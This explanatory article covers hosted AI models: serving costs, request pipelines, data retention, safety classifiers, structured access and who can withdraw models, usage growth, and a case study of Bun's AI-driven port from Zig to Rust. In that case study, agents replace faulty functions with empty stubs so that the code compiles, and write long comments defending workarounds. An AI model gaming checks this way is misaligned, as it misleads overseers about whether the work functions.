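# Trained AI models as online services: how hosting spreads capabilities and who can control them from a distance

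## What it means to put a trained model online

A hosted model is an AI model that runs on computers belonging to its developer or a cloud company, and that people and programs use over the internet. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude work this way. The user sends a question or document and gets text back, while the model stays on the host's computers. Most of the strongest AI models reach the public as hosted services. Some developers instead publish the model as a file that anyone may download and run. This choice affects how fast a model's abilities spread and largely determines who can control the model afterwards.

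### Weights, and the machines that run them

A language model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. During training, a computer adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the function is good at predicting the next piece of text. The resulting numbers are called the model's *weights*, or parameters, and they contain everything the model has learned. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run, study and alter the model without repeating the training.

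Running a large trained model is expensive. The weights have to sit in the memory of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do the arithmetic. Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model whose weights anyone may download, has 405 billion parameters, which fill 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. One Nvidia H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so the weights alone need eleven chips. A conversation in progress also needs working memory. The longest input the model accepts, about 128,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of a word), takes another 123 gigabytes and requires a twelfth chip. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) puts the price of the chips at $300,000 or more. Storing each number in one byte instead of two lowers the minimum to eight chips and about $200,000, not including servers or electricity.

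Downloadable models, known as open-weight models, have since grown larger. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Only about 50 billion of them are used to compute any one token, according to Leung (2026) in *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3*. The next token may use different ones, so the host has to keep them all loaded. According to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the developers of an open-source program for serving models, Kimi K3 barely fits on a machine with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips, and needs at least sixteen B200s. On such hardware, a command of a few lines loads the weights and opens an address to which other programs can send requests, so anybody who has the hardware can become a host. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 License* (2026) lets anyone who obtains a copy of the weights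 use them free of charge.

### The path of one request

Suppose a law firm has a program that summarises contracts. The program contains an internet address, a secret key that identifies the firm's account, and code that puts each request in the format the host expects, but not the model itself. The address and format together make up the *API*, or application programming interface. Each request names a model and contains a few standing instructions followed by the contract.

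The host's software first checks whether the key is valid, whether the account has used up its quota and whether it has permission to use the requested model. Amazon Bedrock, the service through which Amazon's cloud division AWS offers models from several developers, also checks how much data may be stored. AWS's *Data retention* lists settings ranging from no storage to storage with human review. The software uses the setting on the customer's project if there is one, otherwise the account's setting, and otherwise the model's default. Some models require a minimum level of retention. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, for example, requires that AWS be able to keep and review the text. If the law firm has chosen zero retention and requests that model, it gets an error message and the model does not run.

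A request that passes goes to a *safety classifier*, a separate program that screens text. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes a classifier that assigns a type of harm and a level of confidence to a model's inputs and outputs. Depending on its rules, the host may then block the text, record it for later investigation or send the request to another model. When AWS announced Claude Fable 5, for example, it said that Claude Opus 4.8 would answer harmful prompts in a few fields, including cybersecurity.

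Software then converts the request into tokens and adds markers that separate the developer's instructions from the user's text. The GPUs process the prompt, a phase called prefill, and then generate the answer token by token. For Kimi K3, vLLM measured 118 tokens a second for a single user on sixteen GPUs, and 370 when a small second model predicted several tokens ahead for the large one to check. The output can contain reasoning, text for the user and *tool calls*, which are structured requests for the surrounding software to perform an action. The server sorts these into separate fields before sending them back.

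After the answer returns to the law firm's program, OpenAI by default keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days. These may include prompts, responses and classifier results, and customers who want their content excluded must apply for approval. Since March 2023, OpenAI has not trained its models on data sent through the API unless the customer opts in. Under the Zero Data Retention setting, encrypted intermediate results may still remain on the GPU machines for up to 24 hours, and OpenAI still keeps any image that its scanner flags as possible child sexual abuse material.

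### Who stands between the user and the model

The law firm may be dealing with several companies. The *provider* develops the model and offers it to others. The *host* runs it, and may be the provider itself or a cloud company. A *deployer* builds the model into its own product or work, as the law firm has done, and the *user* is the person who interacts with it. A *reseller* may also buy access and sell it on.

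On Bedrock, a model's provider cannot see everything that happens with its model. AWS's *Data protection* describes how the provider delivers the model to AWS, which copies it into accounts that the provider cannot enter, so the provider has no access to the logs there or to customers' prompts and answers. The provider can still set conditions. Anthropic applies its policies for certain "covered models" wherever it offers them, including on third-party clouds. Because Anthropic requires human review for the Claude Fable models, AWS keeps all prompts and answers for up to 30 days, and AWS, not Anthropic, may review them.

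This division of labour is recent and has already changed more than once, along with who can read customers' prompts. In June 2026 AWS began requiring customers who wanted to use certain models to accept a setting that let it share their data with the provider. It has since declared that setting obsolete and says it shares no content with providers. In September The Stack reported another scheme, from Anthropic, in which eligible businesses store the data in their own cloud accounts and Anthropic's systems monitor it there.

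More than one party also has the power to stop the service. AWS may suspend a customer who will not answer questions about a suspected violation. The provider can have a model switched off for everyone. InfoQ (2026) reported that Anthropic, citing a US government directive, asked AWS in June 2026 to revoke all users' access to two models.

Deployers have a smaller domain, but they see and decide a lot within it. Shevlane (2022) gives the example in *Structured Access* of a mathematics chatbot built on GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The deployer's program inserts each user's question into a template with a few sample exchanges, including one that politely declines a question about politics. The model then follows the pattern of these examples. The user sees only the chatbot, but OpenAI can read the whole prompt and could notice if the deployer expanded the product beyond what it had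 promised.

If requests pass through a reseller's computers, the reseller can read them, and the provider may see the reseller's account instead of the customer's. Solaiman and colleagues point out that an interface can hide filters and other layers between the user and the model, and that the model may change without notice.

### Two kinds of remote control

Hosting a model allows two kinds of remote control, and customers have the first. A customer directs a model that runs in someone else's building. If the customer has connected software that carries out tool calls, the model's output can also edit files, run programs or operate machines in other places. How far this control reaches depends on what the customer, or an intruder with the customer's key, has connected.

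The second kind of control belongs to the host and the provider. They can watch the model in use, replace it, tighten the rules or shut it off, for every customer at once. A government that can command either company has this control indirectly. A host that closes an account also ends the first kind of control, because the customer can no longer direct the model or whatever the model was operating. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware keeps the first kind of control, and no host or provider has the second. People who debate how to release AI models have long disagreed about whether that is a benefit or a danger.

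### From internal use to downloadable weights

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts ways of releasing a model into six levels, from fully closed to fully open, using systems that developers announced between 2018 and 2022. Only the developer's staff can use a *fully closed* model, such as Google's image generator Imagen. *Gradual or staged* release happens over time, as when OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months of 2019 while it and outside partners studied the risks. *Hosted access*, in Solaiman's narrow sense, means using a model through a web page or chat window, as people do with the image generator Midjourney. *Cloud-based or API access* lets programs send requests to the model and sometimes lets customers retrain it within limits. A *downloadable* model comes with its weights but without some other components, typically the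 training data. A *fully open* model comes with all its components, as does BLOOM, which an international group of over 1,000 researchers built in public.

Staged release fits this scale a little awkwardly because it is a timetable, while the other five are kinds of access. GPT-2's staged release ended in an ordinary download. Solaiman also treats *gating*, or choosing who gets access, as a separate decision that a developer can combine with hosting or with downloads. Gating works better with hosting because the developer can revoke access later, whereas people who have received a file can pass it on. In 2022 the company Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model and planned to release the weights afterwards, but they leaked after twelve days.

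Solaiman found that language models with fewer than six billion parameters tended to be released more openly, while large companies kept the more powerful ones closed. Size has since become a poor guide to openness. Kimi K3 is free to download, and its parameter count is more than 400 times that six-billion threshold.

A model's position on the gradient shows what its developer makes available, which is not the same as what people can use. *Beyond Release*, the 2025 paper by Solaiman and colleagues, divides access into resourcing (hardware and money), technical usability (interfaces, APIs and the skill they require) and utility (for instance, whether the model handles the user's language). For example, DeepSeek v3, a model from China, has open weights, but running it takes eight Nvidia H200 chips, which cost about $256,000. At the price the paper lists for DeepSeek's own hosted version, $1.10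 per million output tokens, the same money would buy over 230 billion tokens.

In the talk *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release*, Solaiman (2025) asked who in the audience had used a language model through a text box and who had hosted one. Far fewer had hosted one. Solaiman also says that the man who blew up a Cybertruck outside a Trump building in January 2025 had worked on his plan with ChatGPT, and attributes this to the ease of the interface rather than to anything special in the model. A closed model with a good website may therefore reach more people, including those who would do harm, than an open-weight model that needs a rack of GPUs. The argument uses prices and examples, not counts of users, and third-party hosts weaken it somewhat because they sell access to open-weight models by the token too.

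### Structured access

Shevlane makes the best-known argument for hosting models on safety grounds. He defines *structured access* as a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user, which the developer constructs "through technical and often bureaucratic means". It aims to prevent harmful use, whether or not the user intends harm, and to stop users from getting around the restrictions by modifying the system or building their own version of it. *Use controls* serve the first aim and can be part of the software or of the procedure around it. For example, a developer that does not want its model to diagnose patients could remove medicine from the training data, or vet customers and turn away those who plan to use it for diagnosis. *Modification and reproduction controls* serve the second aim by stopping users from removing the use controls.

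In Shevlane's argument, a model is both information and a tool, since people can copy and inspect the file and also put it to work. A developer who can only share information must decide which pieces to release, and Shevlane thinks there is no good place to draw that line. Microsoft researchers once released a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the last piece of code it needed to produce text, because its remarks could be offensive. Users either could not run it or found substitute code online and had a complete, working chatbot. Information is also hard to take back and easy to pass along. Access to a tool is more like a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building and that the owner can cancel.

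Structured access is possible, in principle, for software on the user's own machine. Developers can encrypt the weights, issue licence keys that expire, or build the model so that small changes to its weights ruin it. Shevlane calls this an uphill struggle and reserves it for cases such as self-driving cars, which cannot rely on a connection. He prefers the cloud because the user has no copy to tamper with and the developer can enforce rules that would be difficult to write into a model. With GPT-3, OpenAI allowed keyword extraction, banned spam, and judged tools for writing social media posts case by case. It could watch for violations, block offenders, and change the rules as it learned more. *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, Shevlane's plainer summary, connects this control with the Collingridge dilemma, the idea that by the time a technology's effects are apparent it is too late to reverse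 them. A developer who can still withdraw a model can avoid that dilemma.

This works only if the developer protects the weights from theft and limits queries so that customers cannot train a copy on the model's answers. Outside researchers need more access than a text box gives them. Shevlane suggests that they could submit analysis code for the developer to run on the model, and receive only the results. Monitoring has to respect users' privacy. Decisions about access should not rest with the developer alone, so Shevlane proposes legal standards or a neutral body, perhaps one that hosts many developers' models under common rules.

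The last condition matters most, because the obvious objection to structured access is that it centralises power in AI companies. Shevlane replies that giving everyone the weights leaves each person free to use the technology but gives them no say in how others use it, so if democracy means collective decisions, open release undermines it. He also doubts that wide availability helps the weak, since handcuffs are easy to buy and that has not spread the power to make arrests. These replies have some force against the claim that open weights automatically equalise power, but they don't show that a company's control over access is acceptable while the wider governance is missing. Shevlane concedes this when he says that only such governance would distribute the developer's power.

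Hosting also has a disadvantage for customers, because the provider can withdraw the model. In Shevlane's account, this ability makes hosting safer. But Solaiman and colleagues count it as a benefit of running a model locally that the user keeps the same version and doesn't depend on anyone else. Hosted models come with an expected lifespan. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists a launch on 1 September 2026 and an end of life no sooner than a year later.

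| | Hosted model, weights withheld | Open-weight model on the user's own hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | The host; the provider too, where the contract and technical set-up allow | Whoever runs the machine; the original developer cannot |
| Update | The provider or host, sometimes without notice | Each holder of a copy, who may also keep the old version |
| Withdraw | The provider or host, for all customers at once | Nobody can recall existing copies; websites can stop offering new ones |
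| Inspect | The provider in full; outsiders mostly through inputs and outputs | Anyone with the weights, though the training data may remain secret |
| Retrain | The provider; customers only through a retraining service, if there is one | Anyone with enough computing power and skill, including to remove safeguards |

The last two entries in the left-hand column are less secure than they look. Researchers worked out the sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 models by testing them through the API, as Solaiman notes, and *Beyond Release* cites evidence that retraining can override a closed model's safeguards even when the customer means no harm. Many open-weight models also reach their users through a host. Like any other host, it can monitor its customers and cut them off, but a customer that loses access can use the same weights through a competitor, or run them itself if it can afford the chips.

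## From GPT-3's interface to 1.2 billion weekly users: how fast access spreads

In 2019 OpenAI gave away the weights of its language model GPT-2. A year later it kept the weights of GPT-3 and sold access to the model instead, as it has done with its flagship models ever since. OpenAI had much the same worries about both models, but selling access left it with far more control over GPT-3.

### GPT-2: a release in four steps

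OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of web text. It could continue a given opening in coherent prose for a page or more, though getting a good sample usually took a few tries. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists misuses that worried the company, including misleading news articles, impersonation, and bulk spam and phishing. So OpenAI held back the full model and published one about a twelfth of its size. It released a version with 355 million parameters in May and one with 774 million in August, while outside partners studied the versions not yet public. It released the full model on 5 November, according to Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019).

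The partners used the time to measure how convincing the text was. In August OpenAI reported a Cornell University finding that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had picked out the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist presumably would. By November Cornell had scores for each size of the model. Readers rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10 and the 774-million-parameter version's at 6.72, and OpenAI took the small difference as a reason to publish the full model. It also reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

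OpenAI could not easily find such evidence because it could not monitor the downloaded copies, and it conceded that it could not know of every threat. Holding back the model also did not stop others from building it. By August the company had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a model of the same design with 8.3 billion parameters. MIT Technology Review reported at the time that some AI researchers thought the delay was a smart precaution and others thought it was a publicity stunt. The delay lasted nine months, after which OpenAI had no further say in how anyone used the model.

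### GPT-3: why OpenAI kept the weights

The OpenAI API opened on 11 June 2020 as a private beta, running models from the GPT-3 family. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for selling access rather than publishing the weights. First, the income would pay for research. Second, the models were so large and expensive to run that hardly anyone except big companies could have used a download, whereas an API would let small businesses use them. Third, OpenAI could respond to misuse of an API, so it felt "inherently safer" to start with a few customers and broaden access over time.

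At first OpenAI used this control heavily, requiring every product built on GPT-3 to pass a review before it went live. Reviewers asked how open-ended and risky the product was, who would use it, and what the developer planned to do about misuse. They considered a product more dangerous if it let anyone generate any amount of text from any prompt than if it had a length limit, a fixed topic or a person checking the results. By September OpenAI had received tens of thousands of requests for access.

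OpenAI dropped the waiting list for GPT-3's interface on 18 November 2021, seventeen months after launch. It credited better safeguards, including a content filter and models that followed instructions more reliably (OpenAI, 2021). Developers in supported countries could sign up and start experimenting that day, but OpenAI still reviewed their apps before release and banned categories of content such as political campaigning and sexual material.

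It is hard to tell from outside which of the three reasons mattered most, because the same arrangement serves all of them. OpenAI bills customers through the same accounts that it can monitor and close. There is some evidence for the safety reason. In a comment to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US agency, OpenAI (2024) described how it and Microsoft had disrupted several state-backed hacking groups that were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. It argued that it could not have done so if the groups had been running downloaded copies. This seems right, but the hackers had still managed to get accounts, and OpenAI was defending its own business model.

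### ChatGPT

OpenAI put ChatGPT online on 30 November 2022 and announced a million users five days later. OpenAI (2022) presented the chatbot as a free research preview to gather feedback, and described the model as a sibling of InstructGPT, a kind of model that developers could already use through the API. Much of the jump from tens of thousands of developers to a million users therefore probably came from the chat window and free access. The model was also new and could handle follow-up questions, so the launch doesn't isolate the effects of interface and price, but it fits Solaiman's point about ease of use.

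### Why hosting speeds the spread

The most obvious reason access spreads fast is that customers don't have to buy hardware. *Compute Funds and Pre-trained Models*, by Anderljung, Heim and Shevlane, gives an example from academic research. Training GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million. One published study of the model's bias against Muslims probably used at most 10,000 prompts of about 20 tokens each and received answers of the same length. That makes 400,000 tokens, which would have cost $24 at GPT-3's early price of $0.06 per thousand. The researchers didn't need a cluster of chips or engineers to run one.

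Hosting spares customers from buying hardware, and it also lets them pay only for what they use. A $200,000 machine costs its owner the same whether it answers ten questions or ten million, so buying one makes sense only for people who will keep it busy. A host can keep its machines busy by serving many customers and charge each for the tokens they use. People can then try an idea that will most likely fail, because a failed attempt costs a few dollars.

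Upgrades also spread faster, because the host makes the change once for everyone. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI took no more than a week to make GPT-5.6 Luna the default model for everybody on ChatGPT's free plan and its cheapest paid plan, as Asianet Newsable reported in *ChatGPT Tops 1B Weekly Users As OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.6*. Hundreds of millions of people got a different model without doing anything. Some of them may not have wanted it, since the arrival of GPT-5 a year earlier had provoked a backlash among users.

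The last mechanism is resale. OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021) counted more than 300 applications running on GPT-3 nine months after the API opened. One came from Algolia, a search software company, which built GPT-3 into a product that uses a publisher's archive to answer questions. The Australian broadcaster ABC tried it on its news stories. A reader who asked why volcanoes erupt would have used GPT-3 through Algolia and ABC, probably without having heard of OpenAI. Microsoft went further and licensed GPT-3 for its own products in September 2020 (OpenAI, 2020). Each reseller brings customers the provider did not have to find, and improvements to the model can reach them too.

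### Falling prices

Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* tracks the price of using a model that matches the score of GPT-3.5, the family behind the first ChatGPT, on a multiple-choice exam called MMLU. A million tokens from such a model cost $20 in November 2022 and $0.07 by October 2024. The price fell by a factor of about 286 in 23 months, halving roughly every twelve weeks. At $0.07 per million tokens, the text for the bias study would have cost less than three cents.

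Part of the price drop came from running the same service more efficiently. OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper*, from early 2023, reports that the company had cut ChatGPT's costs by 90% since December and was passing the saving on to API customers. Much of the rest came from smaller models that matched the old score, including the Google model that set the $0.07 price.

The factor of 286 applies to a fixed level of ability, which is rather low by now. Customers who want the best available model pay far more, and prices can differ widely even between models of similar ability. The Polish broadcaster TVN24 reported in *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* that GPT-6.1 Sol, which OpenAI released in September 2026, costs a fifth as much as the slightly stronger GPT-6.1 Astra. A lower price per token also doesn't guarantee a lower bill, because an agent (a model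 that works in a loop of actions and results) may use many thousands of tokens on a job where a chatbot would have written one paragraph.

### Counting the users

*OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, collects OpenAI's announcements of ChatGPT's weekly users. The table lists some of them alongside API traffic. The API figures for 2023 and 2025 come from *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog* (2025), the programmer Simon Willison's notes from an OpenAI conference, and the 2026 figure comes from OpenAI (2026).

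| | ChatGPT users per week | API tokens per minute |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 100 million | 200 million |
| October 2024 | 250 million | – |
| October 2025 | 800 million | 6 billion |
| February–March 2026 | over 900 million | over 15 billion |
| September–October 2026 | 1.2 billion | – |

ChatGPT's weekly users grew twelvefold in just under three years. The number multiplied by 2.5 in the first year, by 3.2 in the second and by 1.5 in the third. ChatGPT approached one billion weekly users about seven months later than OpenAI had planned. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* (2026), citing a report by The Information, attributes the slowdown in the autumn of 2025 to stronger competitors and the reaction to GPT-5.

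Between late 2023 and early 2026, API traffic grew 75-fold while the number of weekly chat users grew ninefold. Fifteen billion tokens a minute is about 22 trillion a day, or roughly 16 trillion words, which is more than 3,000 times the 4.5 billion words a day that GPT-3 was producing in March 2021. The older figure covers only what the model wrote, while the newer one probably includes what customers sent in, so output has probably grown by less than this comparison suggests. Even so, programs account for a large and rising share of demand, and counts of weekly users leave them out.

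"A billion users" has also referred to different counts. ChatGPT's app reached a billion monthly users in May 2026, and the whole service reached a billion weekly users in August. Google and Meta each claim about a billion monthly users for their assistants. A monthly count includes everyone who used the service at least once that month, so it is always at least as high as the weekly count for the same service. TVN24 rightly warns against comparing the two.

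User counts also don't measure how much each customer uses a service. A firm whose programmers run agents all day may count as one customer, and so may a student with a question about photosynthesis. Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) gives figures for OpenAI and for Anthropic, its main competitor for business customers. Anthropic disclosed about 40 million customers in November 2026 and took in $17 billion in its latest quarter. OpenAI has thirty times as many weekly users as Anthropic has customers, but takes in about $10 billion a quarter. The companies count differently, but no plausible correction would make the ranking by users match the ranking by revenue.

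### Who is left out

The world has a little over eight billion people, so about six in seven do not use ChatGPT in a given week. Some use a competitor, and some have no use for any chatbot. Others run into limits that the host has set or that result from how it built and priced the service.

The broadest of these limits exclude whole countries. When OpenAI dropped its waiting list in 2021, developers in Cuba, Iran and Russia, among other countries, still could not sign up, according to AIwire's *OpenAI GPT-3 Waiting List Dropped as GPT-3 Is Fully Released* (2021). Hosting therefore speeds up the spread only where the host or a government permits it. Users in friendly countries can also face delays. OpenAI introduced *dots*, agents that work in the background and act without a prompt, in September 2026, but Pro and business users in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland did not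 get them until December. A payment service that dots can use is open only to subscribers in the United States.

What people can do with ChatGPT depends partly on whether they pay. More than 100 million people do, through private subscriptions or business accounts, which is about one weekly user in twelve. The Plus plan costs $20 a month. For plain questions, the free service may not be much worse. In OpenAI's internal tests, cited by Asianet Newsable, the free model, Luna, made 62% fewer factual errors than an older model, and the paid one, Sol, made about 68% fewer. Those figures cover only factual errors. The larger difference is in what the model can do besides answer questions, because dots come only with a paid plan, and OpenAI has not said whether everyone else will get them.

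The spread of access across languages is harder to measure. OpenAI advertised the API in 2020 for "virtually any English language task", and in March 2021 most developers using it were in North America, Europe, Asia and Australia. OpenAI's models have since become usable in many more languages, but the count of weekly users includes people who get clumsy answers in their own language along with those who get good answers in English.

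### From access to results

Someone with an account, a good model and no language problem may still not get anything valuable done. The surveys that come closest to measuring this give much lower numbers than the user counts.

When the US Census Bureau asked firms whether they use AI, 18% said yes in November 2025 and 22% said yes to the same question in July 2026. That growth, a little over a fifth in eight months, is not far from ChatGPT's over a similar period. But almost four in five firms still reported no use, even though anybody in the US can use ChatGPT for free. The survey counts firms rather than people, so a small firm may count as much as a large one, and an owner may not know what staff do on their own phones. It therefore probably understates how many people use AI at work, but it is better evidence of how many businesses knowingly use it.

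In the consulting firm McKinsey's August 2026 survey, *The state of AI in 2026*, 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect of AI on their earnings before interest and tax stayed at 37%. These figures are managers' own reports, and a project that began in the spring might not affect earnings until the following year. Still, the unchanged share counts against the assumption that wider use is enough to raise profits.

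Programming can be studied more closely because programmers leave records of each stage of their work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, according to a September 2026 account from MIT Sloan, the business school. Downloads showed no corresponding increase. The gain thus shrank at each stage, from writing code to releasing software to attracting users. This is probably because models speed up writing code much more than testing it, reviewing it or choosing what to build. Some of the extra code may also be for private use, which would not appear in download counts, or may reach users later.

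A similar pattern appeared in the first year of the GPT-3 API, when tens of thousands of developers had access and about 300 applications were running. OpenAI's review process held some projects back, and many developers were only experimenting. But even then, getting access took much less work than building something other people would use.

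## The Bun port: software directing a hosted model

In May 2026 the programmer Jarred Sumner used a hosted model to translate Bun, a large piece of software, from one programming language into another in 11 days. Programs sent most of the requests, and copies of the model checked each other's work while Sumner supervised. Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser and gets over 22 million downloads a month.

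Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes the project in unusual detail. He has an interest in the project's success because Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, employs him, and gave him a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the work. But Bun's code and change history are public, so others can check much of what he reports.

Bun consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig, a language in which programmers must release memory themselves when it is no longer needed. If they forget, the program slowly fills the computer's memory, and if they release the same memory twice, it may crash. Bun kept having both kinds of bug. The compiler for Rust, another language, rejects many of these mistakes before the program can run. Sumner estimates that rewriting Bun in Rust by hand would have taken three engineers about a year, with no new features or bug fixes in the meantime, and says his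 team would never have done it.

### How an agent works

Unlike a chatbot, which answers and then waits for the next question, an agent keeps working as software carries out the actions it chooses and sends back the results. Suppose a firm's invoicing program fails a test overnight. A script detects the failure and sends a hosted model the error message, an instruction to fix the fault, and a list of three tools: one to read files, one to change them and one to run the tests.

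The model replies with a tool call that names the reading tool and a file. It can't open the file itself, because it runs in the host's data centre and has no connection to the firm's disk. The agent software on the firm's computer checks that the firm permits the action, opens the file and sends the contents to the model in a new request. The model's next reply is a tool call to change one line, where the program rounds a price too early, and the software makes the change. The model then sends a tool call to run the tests, and the software runs them and sends back the result that all 48 passed. This time the model replies with a sentence of ordinary text and no tool call, so the loop ends without anyone at the firm having typed anything.

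The software in this example needs an API key for the firm's account with the host, and also credentials for the firm's own systems, such as a password for its code store. The software can attach these credentials when it carries out a tool call, so they never have to appear in the model's input. But if the software logs in as an administrator, the model's output can trigger anything an administrator can do, including deleting the code store. A careful firm gives the agent an account with few permissions beyond those the job requires.

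Each request usually has to include the whole history of the job, because the model retains nothing between requests. Late in a long job, the software may send a hundred thousand tokens of history to get back a twenty-token tool call. Hosts therefore save the intermediate results for text the model has already processed and charge less to reuse them. In the Bun port, these cached reads made up 72 billion of about 79 billion tokens, and the model's output made up less than 1%. When the history grows too long for the model, the software replaces it with a summary, a step developers call *compaction*.

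In the invoicing example, a script wrote the requests instead of a person. A second model can also do this, by splitting up a job, handing out the parts and judging the results. People then direct the work only indirectly, and a large company may have thousands of these loops running. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the payment company PayPal manages its loops and other AI programs. PayPal's programs reach more than 100 models through a gateway, which handles about 200 billion tokens a day. A program presents an internal credential, and the gateway checks its permissions and budget before attaching the model vendor's key, which the program never receives. If the permission check breaks down, the gateway refuses the request. PayPal can therefore cut off one of its own agents without the model host's help.

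### Dividing the work among 64 agents

Sumner worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and about 50 of its *dynamic workflows*. A workflow is a program that starts many copies of the model, gives each a task and passes their results on to others. He decided to translate all of Bun at once and keep its structure, so that anyone who knew the Zig code would recognise the Rust. He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust, and Claude wrote up the conclusions as a guide. A workflow then examined every data structure to work out how long its memory had to last.

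Before translating all 1,448 files, Sumner tried three. For each file, one agent wrote the translation, two reviewed it and a fourth applied the corrections. During the port, the reviewers saw the changed code without the reasoning behind it, and had instructions to assume it was wrong. Sumner thinks a model tends to favour code it has just written, much as a human author does. One reviewer found a passage that compiled and looked plausible but would have released the same memory twice, because it handed the memory to a library to release later when Rust would already have released it.

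The full run went wrong within about two minutes because the agents shared one copy of the code, and some used commands that set aside or discarded the others' changes. Sumner had Claude add a ban on those commands to the workflow. He also made four copies of the code and assigned 16 agents to each, for a total of 64. At their fastest, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, but Sumner writes that at that point "absolutely none of it worked yet".

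The compiler then found about 16,000 errors, which the workflows divided among the agents. To get the code to compile, some agents replaced the faulty functions with empty ones, which compile but do nothing. Agents also wrote long comments to defend their workarounds, so Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification. The problem stopped within a few hours. He dealt with most faults by changing the process that produced the code and letting the agents redo the work.

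The last stage was testing. Bun's tests are written in TypeScript, not Zig, so they worked on the new version without changes. One full run makes over a million checks. Two days after the first run on the project's test servers, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. On 14 May the tests passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor that Bun supports. Sumner confirmed that no tests had been skipped, tried some commands by hand and merged the new code into the main version.

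He had not read all of the code. He compared much of the Rust with the Zig himself and checked whether the reviewing agents were catching real discrepancies. For most of the 11 days, he read the workflows' output and had Claude adjust the loops. One engineer could supervise the project because he was mostly checking the reviewing agents' work. This approach is only as safe as the tests and reviews.

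### What it cost and what the line counts leave out

At Anthropic's list prices, the tokens used before the merge would have cost about $165,000. That figure excludes Sumner's time, the computers that ran the tests, and the 11 rounds of automated security review that followed. Even so, it is probably well below the cost of three experienced engineers for a year.

Over 11 days, the 535,496 lines of Zig average about 48,700 lines translated per day, or 10,700 per workflow. The change that Sumner merged added 1,009,272 lines, or roughly 91,800 per day and 20,200 per workflow. The averages per workflow don't mean much, because some workflows translated files while others fixed errors or tidied up.

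Both sets of figures make the achievement look larger than it was. The agents were translating a complete, working program, which is easier than inventing one. Sumner and his colleagues had spent five years deciding what Bun should do and writing the tests that define correct behaviour. The extra lines in the Rust version also do not add features. By July that version had about 780,000 lines, and the team planned to keep reworking them.

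The model produced 690 million tokens of output, about 680 for every line in the merged change. A line of code rarely needs more than a few dozen tokens, so most of the output must have gone into reasoning, reviews and code that the agents later replaced.

The results are a fairer measure of the port than the line counts. Sumner reports that the new version fixes 128 bugs present in the last Zig version. In a test that built the same project 2,000 times, Bun's memory use fell from 6,745 megabytes with the Zig version to 609 with the new one. Claude Code has run on the Rust version since June. Willison (2026) searched the installed program and found the names of 563 Rust source files in it.

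The port also introduced 19 known regressions, or things that worked before the port and broke because of it. The team has fixed all of them. About 4% of the new code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where Rust's compiler does not guarantee the memory protections that were the reason for the move.

Some of the improvement may not be due to Rust. Kelley (2026), in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, recalls that Sumner moved fast in his early days with Zig and took on problems he was not yet equipped to solve. Sumner says that other Zig users do not have Bun's bugs, although he attributes the bugs to the awkward combination of Zig's memory management with JavaScript's. A careful clean-up in Zig might therefore have fixed some of them.

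Sumner's method also depends on access to the model. Gergely writes in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that when the two met, Fable was unavailable because of US export controls. If customers had been doing a similar port at the time, all of their agents would have stopped at once.

### Small errors over many steps

So much checking is needed because the risk of error accumulates over many steps. If an agent has a 99% chance of getting each step right, and one mistake ruins the job, its chance of completing 100 steps correctly is about 37% (0.99^100). For 500 steps, the chance is below 1%.

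If a reviewer catches nine errors in ten and has them corrected, the error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises to about 90%. A second reviewer who catches nine in ten of the remaining errors raises that chance to 99%. In general, if *e* is the error rate per step, *c* the share of errors that checking removes and *n* the number of steps, the chance of success is (1 − *e*(1 − *c*))ⁿ.

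| Checking | Errors left per step | Success over 100 steps | Success over 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 37% | 0.7% |
| One reviewer | 0.1% | 90% | 61% |
| Two independent reviewers | 0.01% | 99% | 95% |

The last row is optimistic for a project like Sumner's, because two copies of the same model are likely to miss many of the same errors. Most of the 19 regressions came from code that looks identical in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one, an action was written inside a check that Rust leaves out of the finished product, so the action was left out too. A person or model comparing the two versions line by line can easily overlook this. The compiler and the tests are more useful as second opinions because they don't share the model's blind spots, though they have their own, as the empty functions showed.

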